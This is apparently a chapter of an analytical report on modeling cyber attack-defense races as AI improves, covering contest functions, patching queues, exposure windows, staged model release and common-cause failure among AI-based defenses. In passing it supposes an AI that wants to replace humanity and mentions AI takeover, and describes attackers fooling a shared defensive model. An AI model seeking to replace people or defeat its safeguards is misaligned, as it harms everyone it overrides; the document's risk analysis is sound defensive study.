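| Deter the attacker completely | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

The defender does best by investing a little, mostly in repair, and accepting a one-in-three chance of a break-in, but this may be bad for everyone else. If customers also lose at least 4 per unit of time, the combined loss is 12 or more, and complete deterrence becomes the cheapest option overall. A law that made the defender liable for its customers' losses could therefore lead it to prevent attacks rather than tolerate them.

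In the model, a better defense can also make attackers try harder. With the repair rate at 1, raising the defender's finding rate from 0.25 to 1 makes the attacker increase its effort from 0.75 to 1, because it has to search harder to win the race. But the attacker's chance of breaking in falls from 75% to 50%. A security team that saw only the extra effort might wrongly conclude that its defense had failed.

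Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration, so the thresholds are not estimates for any real company. The thresholds also hold only if the attacker can see what the defender has done and cares about the cost. A terrorist or a hostile government may value success 100 times as much as a criminal does. The product of the defender's finding and repair rates would then have to be 100 times as high, for example if both rates were ten times as high.

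### When a partial gain in defense does harm

In Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's model of two rivals that can attack each other, the rivals are jointly worst off when neither attack nor defense has a large advantage. A partial improvement in defense can therefore harm both.

The million-dollar contest shows part of the reason. Each side spends $250,000 when *k* is 1, but only $90,000 when *k* is 9 or 1/9. Extra forces make the most difference when the sides are evenly matched. When attack is much easier than defense, striking first matters more than having a larger army. Napoleon invaded Austria in 1805 with about 210,000 men and Prussia in 1806 with about 160,000, and he took each capital within months. Russia was much harder to invade, so he spent half a year building an army of 685,000, most of whom died, deserted or became prisoners.

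Wars also last longer when attack is harder. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe treat a war as a series of operations, each with a 1 ÷ (*k* + 1) chance of ending in stalemate and leading to another. The expected number of operations is (*k* + 1) ÷ *k*, which is 1.1 when *k* is 10, 2 when *k* is 1, and 11 when *k* is 1/10. (One of the paper's formulas inverts this fraction, but its argument is based on the correct version.) When *k* is 1/10, a war would be terrible but is unlikely to start, since each country can deter the other with a small army. At intermediate values of *k*, deterrence takes a large army, and the war is long if deterrence fails.

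If better defenses lower *k* from 9 to 1 in the million-dollar contest, the two sides' combined spending rises from $180,000 to $500,000, but the defender's expected cost falls from $990,000 to $750,000. Whether the change is harmful depends on whose costs count. For two countries that might each be the attacker or the defender, combined spending is the right measure, and the partial gain in defense can do harm. For a hospital facing criminals, the partial gain is good, because hardly anyone would count the criminals' spending as a loss.

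The case for a large offensive advantage depends on the peace that follows the war. In the model, the winner takes over the loser and never has to pay for an army again. The loser gets nothing, but the winner can gain more than the loser loses. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe give the example of Japan, where new siege cannons and professional armies helped three warlords end more than a century of civil war, and a long peace followed. This reasoning doesn't apply to a terrorist with a pathogen or an AI that wants to replace humanity, because a quick victory by either would not bring the survivors peace.

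The result also disappears if war is so destructive that even a country certain of victory would lose more than it gained. Neither country then attacks, whatever the value of *k*. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe think this may be true today for much of the world because of nuclear weapons. They also warn that governments have often expected a quick victory and got a long war, as Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

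For rivals who could realistically fight, a modeler should calculate the danger at each stage of a defensive program as well as at the end. A program that lowers *k* from 9 to 1/9 has to take it through 1 on the way, and the harm the program does depends on how long *k* stays there.

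## Modeling races to find, exploit and repair flaws

A contest success function gives the chance that an attack succeeds, but not how long anything takes. Timing matters in software security because attackers can use a flaw until its owner repairs it.

Modelers include time by using *queueing theory*, the mathematics of waiting lines. New flaws join the line at some rate and leave it when the owner repairs them or, in some models, when an attacker exploits them. The flaws still waiting are the *backlog*. If 10 flaws arrive each week and the staff can repair only 8, the backlog grows by about 100 a year.

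If an average of 10 flaws arrive each week and the staff can repair more than 10, the backlog stays limited, and its length depends on the spare capacity. This spare capacity, the rate at which flaws can be repaired minus the rate at which they arrive, is the *effective patching rate*. In the simplest queue, with random arrivals and one repair at a time, a flaw lasts on average 1 ÷ (effective patching rate) after it joins the line. That is half a week if the staff can repair 12 flaws a week and a full week if they can repair 11, so losing a twelfth of the repair capacity doubles the average time a flaw lasts.

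Equal progress in attack and defense might not cancel out. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modeled the race between patching and exploitation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET reports that if attackers could write exploits and defenders could write patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than with 2022 technology. This is probably because a patch protects nobody until the owner installs it. Three models from 2026 examine the question further.

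### Everything four times as fast

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, assume that each flaw waits until the owner repairs it or an attacker exploits it, whichever comes first. The owner's repair capacity is fixed. The rate of exploits grows with the backlog, because more open flaws give attackers more targets. All figures are per unit of time:

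| Scenario | New flaws | Repair capacity | Exploits, as published | Exploits, new flaws minus repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| AI speeds up everything fourfold | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| AI speeds up everything except repair | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The last column is a check on the published figures. In this model, attackers eventually exploit every flaw that the owner doesn't repair. If 5 flaws arrive and the owner repairs at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5, so the published figures look too low. But the pattern is the same in both columns.

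When everything speeds up fourfold, the backlog doesn't change and exploits rise exactly fourfold, from 2.06 to 8.24, although the paper's introduction says they can rise "superlinearly" even when both sides speed up equally. Exploits rise more than proportionally only when repair stays slow, reaching 6.4 times the original figure in the published column and 7 times in the other.

The fourfold rise in exploits occurs because new flaws also arrive four times as fast and attackers still exploit the same share of them. If programmers use AI to write four times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, four times as many break-ins is plausible. If the flow of new flaws instead stays at 5 while repair and exploitation speed up fourfold, the owner can repair 10, twice as many as arrive, and the model gives only about 0.1 exploits. The flow of new flaws would have to rise to about 12.5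 to bring exploits back to 2.5.

In Yun and colleagues' model, equal progress by attackers and defenders is dangerous only if AI also greatly increases the flow of new flaws. They count both the creation of a flaw and its discovery as an arrival, which makes this flow hard to estimate. A tool that finds old flaws faster would increase this flow only until few were left.

Spare repair capacity also matters a lot. In another of Yun and colleagues' examples, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. Attackers exploit 6.79 of them if the owner can repair 100 in that time, but only 0.29 if the owner can repair 200.

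The test of the queue on real data used 4,410 flaws from 260 open-source projects, reported between December 2016 and May 2024. The record was split into ten regimes, with the queue fitted separately to each. The fitted queues reproduced the distribution of backlog sizes about as well as resampling the data did. This is decent evidence that a queue describes the backlog, although ten separate fits give a model a lot of freedom. The test doesn't support the exploit figures, because the data doesn't record exploits.

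Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, gave a similar model a harder test. Using only the times at which a logistics company opened and closed its security tickets, they estimated how many people were working on them and how fast. For one period they estimated 107 people, and the company's records showed 106. But they estimated that these people closed 32.9 tickets a day, when the real figure was 23.6. An error of that size, 39%, could make a growing backlog look like a shrinking one. Their estimates for the other two periods were within 10%.

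An owner may also be able to shrink the backlog without adding staff. In a simulation by Yun and colleagues, an algorithm moved repair effort to times when the open-source backlog was large, which cut the average backlog from 268 flaws to 147 without increasing total effort. This is probably a best case, because the algorithm could move effort between years, while a real team can't save unused hours from quiet weeks for later.

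### When discovery outruns repair

A backlog is more dangerous when one compromised computer gives access to others. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, adds these connections, and also separates hidden flaws from the ones that defenders know about. AI helps defenders find the hidden flaws *k* times as fast, but does nothing for the staff who repair them. The backlog of known flaws stays under control if

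*k* × (real flaws found per month without AI) < flaws the staff can repair per month

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's software has 2,000 hidden flaws and gains 20 more each month. Each month the company finds 1% of the hidden flaws, or 20, and can repair up to 50. AI can then speed up discovery 2.5-fold, to 50 flaws a month, before a backlog forms.

If AI speeds up the search fivefold, the company finds about 100 flaws in the first month and can repair only half of them. Discoveries then fall as fewer hidden flaws remain, and eventually return to 20 a month, the rate at which the company creates new flaws. The staff can easily keep up with that long-run rate, but the backlog peaks at about 410 flaws after 20 months and takes about four years from the start to clear.

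The company may not be worse off during those four years. At the peak of the backlog it has about 1,000 hidden flaws and 410 known ones, compared with 2,000 before it had the AI. Faghani's equations count only the known flaws as exposure to attack, so in the model a flaw is harmless until the defenders find it. That could be roughly right if attackers learn of flaws mainly from leaked or published findings. But if attackers have the same AI and can find the hidden flaws themselves, the company may well be safer with its backlog than it was before it had the AI.

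The connections between systems add another threshold. An intrusion dies out if each compromised system leads to fewer than one more, on average, before the defenders isolate it. Faghani's condition is

strength of spread × ρ < rate at which defenders isolate compromised systems

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections, a measure of how readily the whole network passes an intrusion on. A larger backlog raises ρ, because systems with more unrepaired flaws are easier to enter. *Segmentation*, which means dividing a network so that an intrusion stays in one part, lowers it. A company with a large backlog can therefore still contain an intrusion if its systems are well separated, and a company with a small backlog can lose everything if they aren't.

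Faghani then simulated 260 connected systems, a few of them with very many connections, with AI finding flaws eight times as fast as before. The paper's abstract says that segmentation can limit the spread better than faster repair alone in networks of this kind. The results show the opposite:

| Defense | Known flaws per system | Risk score | Size of the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair capacity doubled | 0.33 | 0.657 | 0.587 |
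| Connections weakened by 60% (segmentation) | 0.88 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.623 | 0.548 |

With neither defense, the size of the cascade was 0.838, so segmentation alone barely helped.

The model's formulas suggest why. The chance that an attacker can get into a system from a compromised neighbor depends partly on the factor 1 − e^(−0.55 × known flaws). At the average backlogs in the table, this factor is about 17% with doubled repair and 38% with segmentation. Segmentation also cuts the strength of each connection by 60%, which reduces the 38% to about 15%. The two defenses therefore limit the spread about equally, but faster repair also protects the systems that attackers enter directly.

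This doesn't show which defense a real company should buy. Doubling repair might cost far more or far less than weakening the connections by 60%. The network and its parameters are also invented, and in every version the attackers take over systems carrying a fifth of the network's total importance within the first two or three of 70 time steps. Segmentation might do better against a slower attack that leaves defenders time to isolate the first systems.

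### Attackers who attract more attackers

In Yun and colleagues' main model, a flaw leaves the queue after its first exploit, but real attackers can use one flaw against many victims. In a 2026 campaign that exploited newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents. The attacker got into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

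*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) gives each flaw its own growing crowd of attackers. New attackers arrive independently at rate *v*. Each active attacker also attracts others at rate λ, carries out an exploit at rate θ, and then leaves. Apart from the independent arrivals, the crowd therefore grows on average at rate *g* = λ − θ per attacker. This is a *branching process*, a type of model also used for epidemics.

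Meanwhile, the defenders have to discover the flaw, which they do at rate *d*, and then repair it. Repairs go through a queue with effective patching rate *p*. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if *g* is less than *d* and also less than *p*. In that case, the paper's formula simplifies to

exploits per flaw = θ*v* × [*d*² + *dp* + *p*² − *g*(*d* + *p*)] ÷ [*dp*(*d* − *g*)(*p* − *g*)]

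As *g* gets close to either *d* or *p*, the denominator approaches zero and the number of exploits shoots up.

In the paper's example, λ and *v* are both 0.4 and θ is 0.25, so the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15. The discovery rate is 0.25. Defenders can repair flaws at a rate of 1 and new flaws arrive at 0.8, so the effective patching rate is 0.20. Both defensive rates are higher than the crowd's growth rate, and the formula gives 34 exploits per flaw.

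Suppose AI doubles the capabilities of both sides. The attackers' λ and *v* rise to 0.8, and because θ stays at 0.25, growth rises to 0.55, more than three times its earlier value. The defenders' discovery rate rises to 0.50, and their effective patching rate rises sixfold, to 2 − 0.8 = 1.20. Repair, previously the slower defense, is now well above the growth rate. Discovery is now the slower one, and since 0.50 is less than 0.55, the expected number of exploits is unbounded.

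Equal speedups to attack and defense can change the outcome here because it depends on differences between rates. Doubling λ and the repair rate doesn't double λ − θ or the effective patching rate, so the margins between attack and defense can shrink, grow or change sign. A modeler has to compare the attack's growth with each stage of the defense, because speeding up a fast stage further can't make up for another that is too slow to keep up with the attack.

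The defenders in this example need more than a 2.2-fold gain to offset a twofold gain in attack, since 2.2 × 0.25 just equals 0.55. A gain of about 2.27 restores the original 34 exploits per flaw, and a gain of 2.5 cuts them to about 7. A small error in forecasting the defenders' progress could therefore cause a large error in the predicted number of exploits per flaw.

But the figure of 2.2 depends on the assumption that discovery and repair speed up by the same factor. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed sum of the discovery and repair rates, exploits are fewest when the discovery rate equals the effective patching rate. After the doubling, the sum is 0.50 + 2.00 = 2.50. If the defenders could change the split to 0.85 for discovery and 1.65 for repair, both *d* and *p* would be 0.85, and the average would be about 4 exploits per flaw, compared with the original 34.

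With the best split, raising the sum by more than 52% would keep the average finite. This assumes that a unit of discovery takes the same resources as a unit of repair, which may be badly wrong, and people who repair software can't always switch to finding flaws. Still, a defender who notices that the bottleneck has moved may need much less than a 2.2-fold gain.

### Which rates double?

Cosandal and colleagues hold two rates fixed when they double the rest: the arrival of new flaws, and the rate θ at which each attacker carries out an exploit and leaves. They do this to isolate the effects of AI on the other rates, but the choice turns out to decide the result. The formula gives these figures for other choices:

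| Rates that double | Attacker growth | Discovery | Effective patching | Exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attracting attackers; discovery and repair | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |
| The same, plus each attacker's exploit rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| Every rate, including new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

The last row agrees with Yun and colleagues. If every rate doubles, the same race takes half the time. Attackers still exploit each flaw 34 times, but there are twice as many flaws, so total exploits double.

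The third row is more surprising, because faster attackers do less damage. In the model, attackers attract others only while they are active, so those who finish sooner attract fewer. Cosandal and colleagues point out that a higher exploit rate can therefore reduce the number of exploits. It would be rash to rely on this effect, because an attacker who publishes a working exploit can keep attracting others long after moving on to another target. In that case, the third row is too optimistic.

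The assumption that "both sides get twice as good" is therefore incomplete unless the modeler says which rates AI changes and by how much. AI could plausibly increase all the rates in the table, but there is no reason to expect it to increase them equally.

### What an infinite average means

The average number of attacks per flaw can be unbounded even if every flaw is eventually repaired after finitely many attacks, because a few flaws last much longer than the rest. Suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws each month, while the exploits on each surviving flaw triple. After ten months only one flaw in 1,024 is left, but it has 59,049 times as many exploits as at the start. Each further month adds more to the average than the month before, so the average has no limit.

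In the example of Cosandal and colleagues, most flaws actually become *less* dangerous when both sides double. The median time until repair falls from 7.5 units to 2.3. The next table uses their equations to compare flaws that last equally long relative to others in the same scenario:

| How long the flaw lasts | Expected exploits before doubling | Expected exploits after doubling |
|---|---|---|
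| Median | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Longer than 99% of flaws | 380 | 185 |
| Longer than 99.9% | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Longer than 99.99% | 14,000 | 30,000 |
| Average over all flaws | 34 | Unbounded |

Only about one flaw in a thousand gets worse. Whether the doubling is a disaster depends on the measure, as it did for the clinics that moved to a shared data center. A small company with 50 flaws would probably be better off. A government responsible for millions of computers, or a software company whose product is widely used, has good reason to worry about what the last rows show.

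The extreme rows also depend on attackers multiplying exponentially for as long as a flaw lasts, which they can't do because attackers and victims would run out. Cosandal and colleagues also present a version in which interest in a flaw fades after the first attacker finds it. In that version, the expected number of exploits is always finite, though it can be large, and there is no sharp line between safety and disaster. A modeler has to estimate how quickly interest fades.

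Another reason to distrust the sharp line is that Cosandal and colleagues assume very long delays become exponentially rare. Yun and colleagues found a *heavy tail* in the open-source data, meaning that extremely long repair times were much more common than an exponential curve predicts. Because such a tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the average would be infinite, however good the defense was, if the number of attackers grew exponentially at any rate above zero. A realistic model therefore needs some limit on the number of attackers.

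Cosandal and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations of at least a million flaws, and the results matched closely. This shows that the mathematics is right, but the simulations share the formulas' assumptions, so they can't show how real attackers behave.

### When the rates keep changing

In the examples from all three models, AI raises the rates once and they then stay put. Real capabilities will probably keep changing, partly in response to what the other side does. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers, let the attackers' capability *A* and the defenders' accumulated prevention *P* change over time. Prevention means removing or hardening things that an attacker could use, such as an AI agent's authority to make irreversible payments. With the monograph's illustrative numbers,

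rate of change of *A* = *A* × (0.5e^(−*P*) − 0.1)

rate of change of *P* = 0.3 − 0.5*A*

Prevention slows the growth of the attackers' capability because it leaves them less to gain. More capable attackers find new ways to do harm, which wears prevention down. The two sides balance at *A* = 0.6 and *P* = 1.61, but the balance is unstable. From almost any other starting point, either prevention builds up and the attackers' capability shrinks away, or prevention runs out and their capability grows without limit.

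In this model, whether attackers are contained depends on the starting levels of both attackers and prevention. Attackers who start at 0.3 are contained if prevention starts above about 0.7, but attackers who start at 0.9 are contained only if it starts above about 2.5. A level of prevention that would have been enough early on can therefore be far too low later.

Nagaraj and Lee also compare the cost of detection with the cost of removing a dangerous function. Detection has to improve as attackers become more capable. In their example, with costs discounted at 10% a year, detection costs a total of 5 if the attackers' capability stays constant and 50 if it grows by 9% a year. Removing the function costs 2 in either case. They acknowledge that the two measures have different benefits, because in their model detection limits reversible harm and removal prevents irreversible harm. A bank also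 can't remove every function that an attacker might abuse, since it needs some of them to do business.

The model still holds part of the defense fixed. Nagaraj and Lee note that they don't model the defenders' capability as evolving separately, and in the equations above the defenders build prevention at a constant rate of 0.3, however much AI improves. If AI doubled that rate, defenders could contain attackers who began at 0.9 from a starting level of about 1.0 instead of 2.5.

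## Adding the delays before a defense protects anyone

Many defenses take years to reach the people they should protect. Someone has to invent the defense, test it, win approval for it, manufacture it, install it and keep it working. AI may speed up only some of these stages.

Suppose engineers want to build a device that spots intruders in hospital computer networks. The times in this table are invented:

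| Stage | Months | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 6 | Engineers design the device |
| Testing | 6 | They check that it doesn't disrupt medical equipment |
| Approval | 6 | A regulator reviews the tests |
| Manufacture | 6 | A factory builds enough devices |
| Installation | 36 | Hospitals find the money and staff, then fit the devices |

If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the whole process takes about 55 months instead of 60. Halving the installation time would cut the total to 42 months. Stages can also overlap. A factory that starts production during the regulator's review saves six months, but its owner loses money if the regulator rejects the device.

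Defenses need continual upkeep. Suppose that each year a third of the unprotected hospitals install the device and a tenth of the protected ones let it lapse. Coverage stops growing when as many hospitals let the device lapse as install it. This happens at about 77% coverage, so nearly a quarter of hospitals are exposed at any time.

Installation can fail even when the defense is finished and free. Murphy and Stone describe such a case in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. On March 6, 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax began patching at once but missed one old application. Intruders got in on May 13, and Equifax didn't notice until July 30. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of the company's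 systems, but Equifax hadn't followed the advice.

### How a capability reaches attackers

Attackers face delays too. Typically, a leading company demonstrates a capability, and the cost of using it falls. Then someone publishes the *weights* of a comparable model (the numbers that determine its behavior), so anyone can download and modify it. Attackers still have to learn how to use the model in a real attack.

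In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why a new capability usually starts with a few rich companies. Training an AI to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more people reach a given level of performance (the *access effect*). But the same progress gives everyone more performance for their money (the *performance effect*), so the biggest spenders reach each new capability first. By the time a small group catches up, the biggest spenders have something better. They could use their lead to find software flaws before criminals with weaker AI do.

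This head start is valuable only if someone uses it, and the company with the best AI usually doesn't run the hospitals that need protection. Pilz and colleagues also describe several ways to lose it:

- The company may not notice that its model has a dangerous capability until the public is already using it.
- The capability may first appear in a small, specialized model. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3.
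- Performance may reach a ceiling, which lets everyone else catch up.
- A better model may not help the defender. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.
- Someone may publish or steal the weights. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after researchers could first request it, as Bernardi and colleagues note.

In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this head start an *adaptation buffer*, a term that has caught on. It is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Governments can keep track of the few companies that reach the frontier because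 getting there stays expensive, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so the buffer always runs out. Toner applies this argument only to people misusing AI and is much less hopeful that gradual adaptation would work against an AI takeover.

Recent buffers look short. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in tests run during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. These figures measure how long it takes for a comparable model to become available, and an attack may come much later or never.

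### Calculating the exposure window

The *exposure window* is the time during which attackers have a capability and the matching defense is not yet in place. Let *A* be the time until attackers can use the capability and *D* the time until the defense is in place, both counted from the first demonstration. Then

exposure window = *D* − *A*, or zero if the defense arrives first

To attack, a criminal group needs a model that will comply with its requests and enough money to run it. *A* is therefore the time until the group has both, plus the time it takes to build a working attack with the model.

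Suppose a capability costs $10 million to use when a company first demonstrates it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the capability costs about $770,000 after one year and $59,000 after two. An attacker with $50,000 needs a 200-fold fall, which takes

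ln 200 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 2.1 years

If open models lag by about as much as they have recently, open weights would arrive well before then, so the attacker's obstacle is money. If the attacker can use the model straight away and the hospital device takes five years, the exposure window is 2.9 years. If the capability had cost only $20,000 at the start, the window would open as soon as a comparable open model came out, perhaps after six months.

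The window is longer for attackers with more money. A government with $10 million has the capability from the first day, so hospitals are exposed to its attacks for the full five years. A criminal with $5,000 waits just 11 months longer than one with $50,000, so the number of possible attackers can grow quickly once the first criminals can afford the attack.

The length of exposure also differs between hospitals. In the timetable above, installation runs from month 24 to month 60. If hospitals install the device at a steady pace, the average hospital is exposed to the $50,000 attacker for about 17 months and the last one for 35.

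### How far to trust the 13-fold figure

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. The estimate comes from five tests of math, science and games of skill (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). A test question is short and has a known answer, while breaking into a hospital takes many steps, some of which fail, and the hospital's staff may respond. The attacker may also have to pay for accomplices, servers or laboratory equipment. If those cost $60,000 and AI doesn't make them cheaper, an attacker with $50,000 can't afford the attack even if the AI is free.

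Other estimates give a slower fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracks posted prices across the market and finds that quality-adjusted prices about halved each year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time until $50,000 is enough | Exposure window with a five-year defense |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 2.1 years | 2.9 years |
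| 10-fold | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 5-fold | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| About 2-fold | 7.3 years | None |

Zhu also finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text, and customers pay by the amount of text. If attacks follow that pattern, the $50,000 attacker may never get the capability by waiting for lower prices.

The 13-fold figure is probably closer for the AI part of the cost, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using the cheapest model that is good enough, and an attacker can choose that model. But they also found that the cost of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, at a rate of about 75-fold a year when the score is newly reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily, the 200-fold fall takes about 1.7 years instead of 2.1. A modeler should run the calculation with several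 rates, and with a separate figure for the costs that AI doesn't reduce.

### The organizations that get protection last

Murphy and Stone argue that many organizations with weak security have been safe mainly because nobody bothered to attack them. Skilled criminals were scarce, and each attack took a lot of their time. Suppose that attacking a small clinic earns $5,000 on average but costs $20,000 in skilled work, so it isn't worth doing. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the attack becomes profitable even though the clinic's security hasn't changed.

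AI may also shorten the time the clinic has to respond. When a software company releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, and AI makes this faster. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to hide clues about who carried out an attack, so fewer criminals will fear arrest.

Murphy and Stone have strong evidence that organizations are slow to install defenses. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. In 2017, the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers and cost more than $4 billion, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Their evidence that cheap AI will lead poorer criminals to attack small targets is weaker, because they attribute WannaCry to North Korea and the Equifax theft to Chinese state actors, neither of which was short of money.

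AI helps these organizations too, but more slowly. If a large software company uses AI to write safer code, its customers benefit when they install the next update. A tool that monitors a network for intruders is harder to spread, because someone has to fit it to each organization's different mix of old and new systems. Many organizations also raise their security budgets only after an attack. If thousands suffer attacks in the same year, they will all try to hire from the same small pool of experts.

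Average security can therefore improve while the weakest organizations become less safe. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 10% chance of a break-in every year, or 100 break-ins on average. AI then lowers the chance to 4% for the 800 best-run organizations and raises it to 25% for the other 200. The total falls to 82, but the weaker group now suffers 50 break-ins instead of 20. If that group includes most of the country's rural hospitals, total harm may well have risen. A model needs at least two groups of defenders to show this.

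### Four ways to shorten the window

The hospital example gives a rough comparison of the options. The baseline is the 2.9-year window, with defenders beginning work on the day of the demonstration.

| Change | Exposure window |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 years |
| Attackers get the capability a year later | 1.9 years |
| Defenders get access 90 days before the demonstration | 2.7 years |
| Defenders start work a year before the demonstration | 1.9 years |
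| Installation takes half as long | 1.4 years |
| The one-year delay, the one-year early start and faster installation together | None |

Delaying a model's release helps only to the extent that it slows attackers more than defenders. If keeping the model private delays attackers by 12 months and the makers of the hospital device by eight, the window of exposure shrinks by four months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends that anyone proposing a restriction name the groups it would affect, list the substitutes each could turn to, and state what protection will be ready and when. A single company can't delay access for long if a rival publishes a comparable model within months.

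Toner supports short delays but opposes trying to keep a fixed capability out of people's hands indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on AI would similarly become more invasive and less effective each year. This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions for decades, but a much weaker one against a year's delay while hospitals finish installing a defense.

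Supporters of open release argue that it also helps defenders, because more researchers can examine the models and find their weaknesses. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that open-weight models have weaker protections and that nobody can recall them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers open a model in stages as they show that each stage is safe. A company can end a delay at any time but can't undo a release, so it makes sense to require more evidence for releasing than for waiting.

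*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives a reason defenders may need a head start even if AI helps both sides equally. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a flaw into a working attack. Defenders need 10 days to write a patch and 15 to test and install it, so they finish five days ahead. AI then makes writing attacks and patches ten times as fast but doesn't speed up testing or installation. Attackers now need three days and defenders 16, so the defenders finish 13 days late. Giving defenders the AI two weeks early would close the gap.

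In the paper's model, releasing to defenders first is the AI company's best choice in 80–95% of the cases sampled. The inputs were plausible guesses from language models taking part in a Delphi exercise. Early access mostly helps with flaws that already exist. If a programmer introduces a new flaw a year later, attackers and defenders have the same AI, and the defenders are again 13 days late.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests a standard 90-day period in which major software developers could search their own products with a new AI tool, with technical help from the company that made it. That is long enough for a patch that takes 16 days, but it makes little difference to a defense that takes five years.

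The other objection is about who gets access. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, finds that early access to an Anthropic model helped large American technology firms find and fix more flaws but put firms in other countries at a disadvantage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a country's defenders may also lose access because of price, poor infrastructure or another government's export rules. A hospital that builds its security around a foreign model needs a plan for what to do if it loses access.

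**Preparing early.** Defenders can start work before anyone demonstrates a dangerous capability. Toner argues that better forecasts lengthen the buffer by starting it sooner, and gives the example of trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. Governments could use the extra time to stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from a major cyberattack.

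The forecast may be wrong, but starting early can still be worth the money. Suppose that starting a year early adds $10 million to the cost, and that a year of exposure would cost $80 million if the threat appears. Starting early is then worthwhile if the threat has more than a one-in-eight chance of appearing. Defenses that work against many threats, such as offline backups, are a safer investment because they don't depend on predicting the right one. Forecasts can also miss a sudden jump in capabilities. Toner points out that a new technique might make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

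**Funding installation.** In the hospital example, halving the installation time shortens the total delay more than any other single change, because installation takes more than half of the five years. Murphy and Stone propose that governments pay part of the cost of security audits for small organizations and let consumers sue companies that lose their data through negligence. They expect lawsuits to influence large companies more than small ones, which may not know the rules or have the staff to follow them.

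More money may not speed up the work if there aren't enough trained people to do it, so funding has to start before a wave of attacks makes them even harder to hire. Some organizations have money and staff but still can't get the work done. Equifax had a security executive, an audit and a list of due dates, so a subsidy probably wouldn't have helped it. Murphy and Stone recommend putting one senior person in charge of security changes and measuring how long each patch takes to reach every machine.

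## When the defenses depend on the same AI

A defense can arrive on time and still fail along with all the others. Suppose a hospital uses AI for three layers of protection. One system checks its software for flaws, another watches its network for intruders, and a third isolates any computer that an intruder enters. Each layer fails against one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

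0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

But the three systems may run on copies of one model, and an attacker who learns how to fool that model gets past all of them. This is a *common-cause failure*, one event that defeats several defenses at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, adds a term for it to the calculation for two barriers. For three layers, if the shared cause has probability *c* and the layers otherwise fail independently at rates *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, then

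chance that all three fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁*q*₂*q*₃

If *c* is 5%, the result is 5% + 95% × 0.1%, or about 5.1%. That is 51 times the 0.1% you get by multiplying the failure rates. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so improving the layers barely helps. A fourth AI layer with the same weakness lowers the risk from 5.10% to 5.01%, while halving *c* lowers it to 2.6%.

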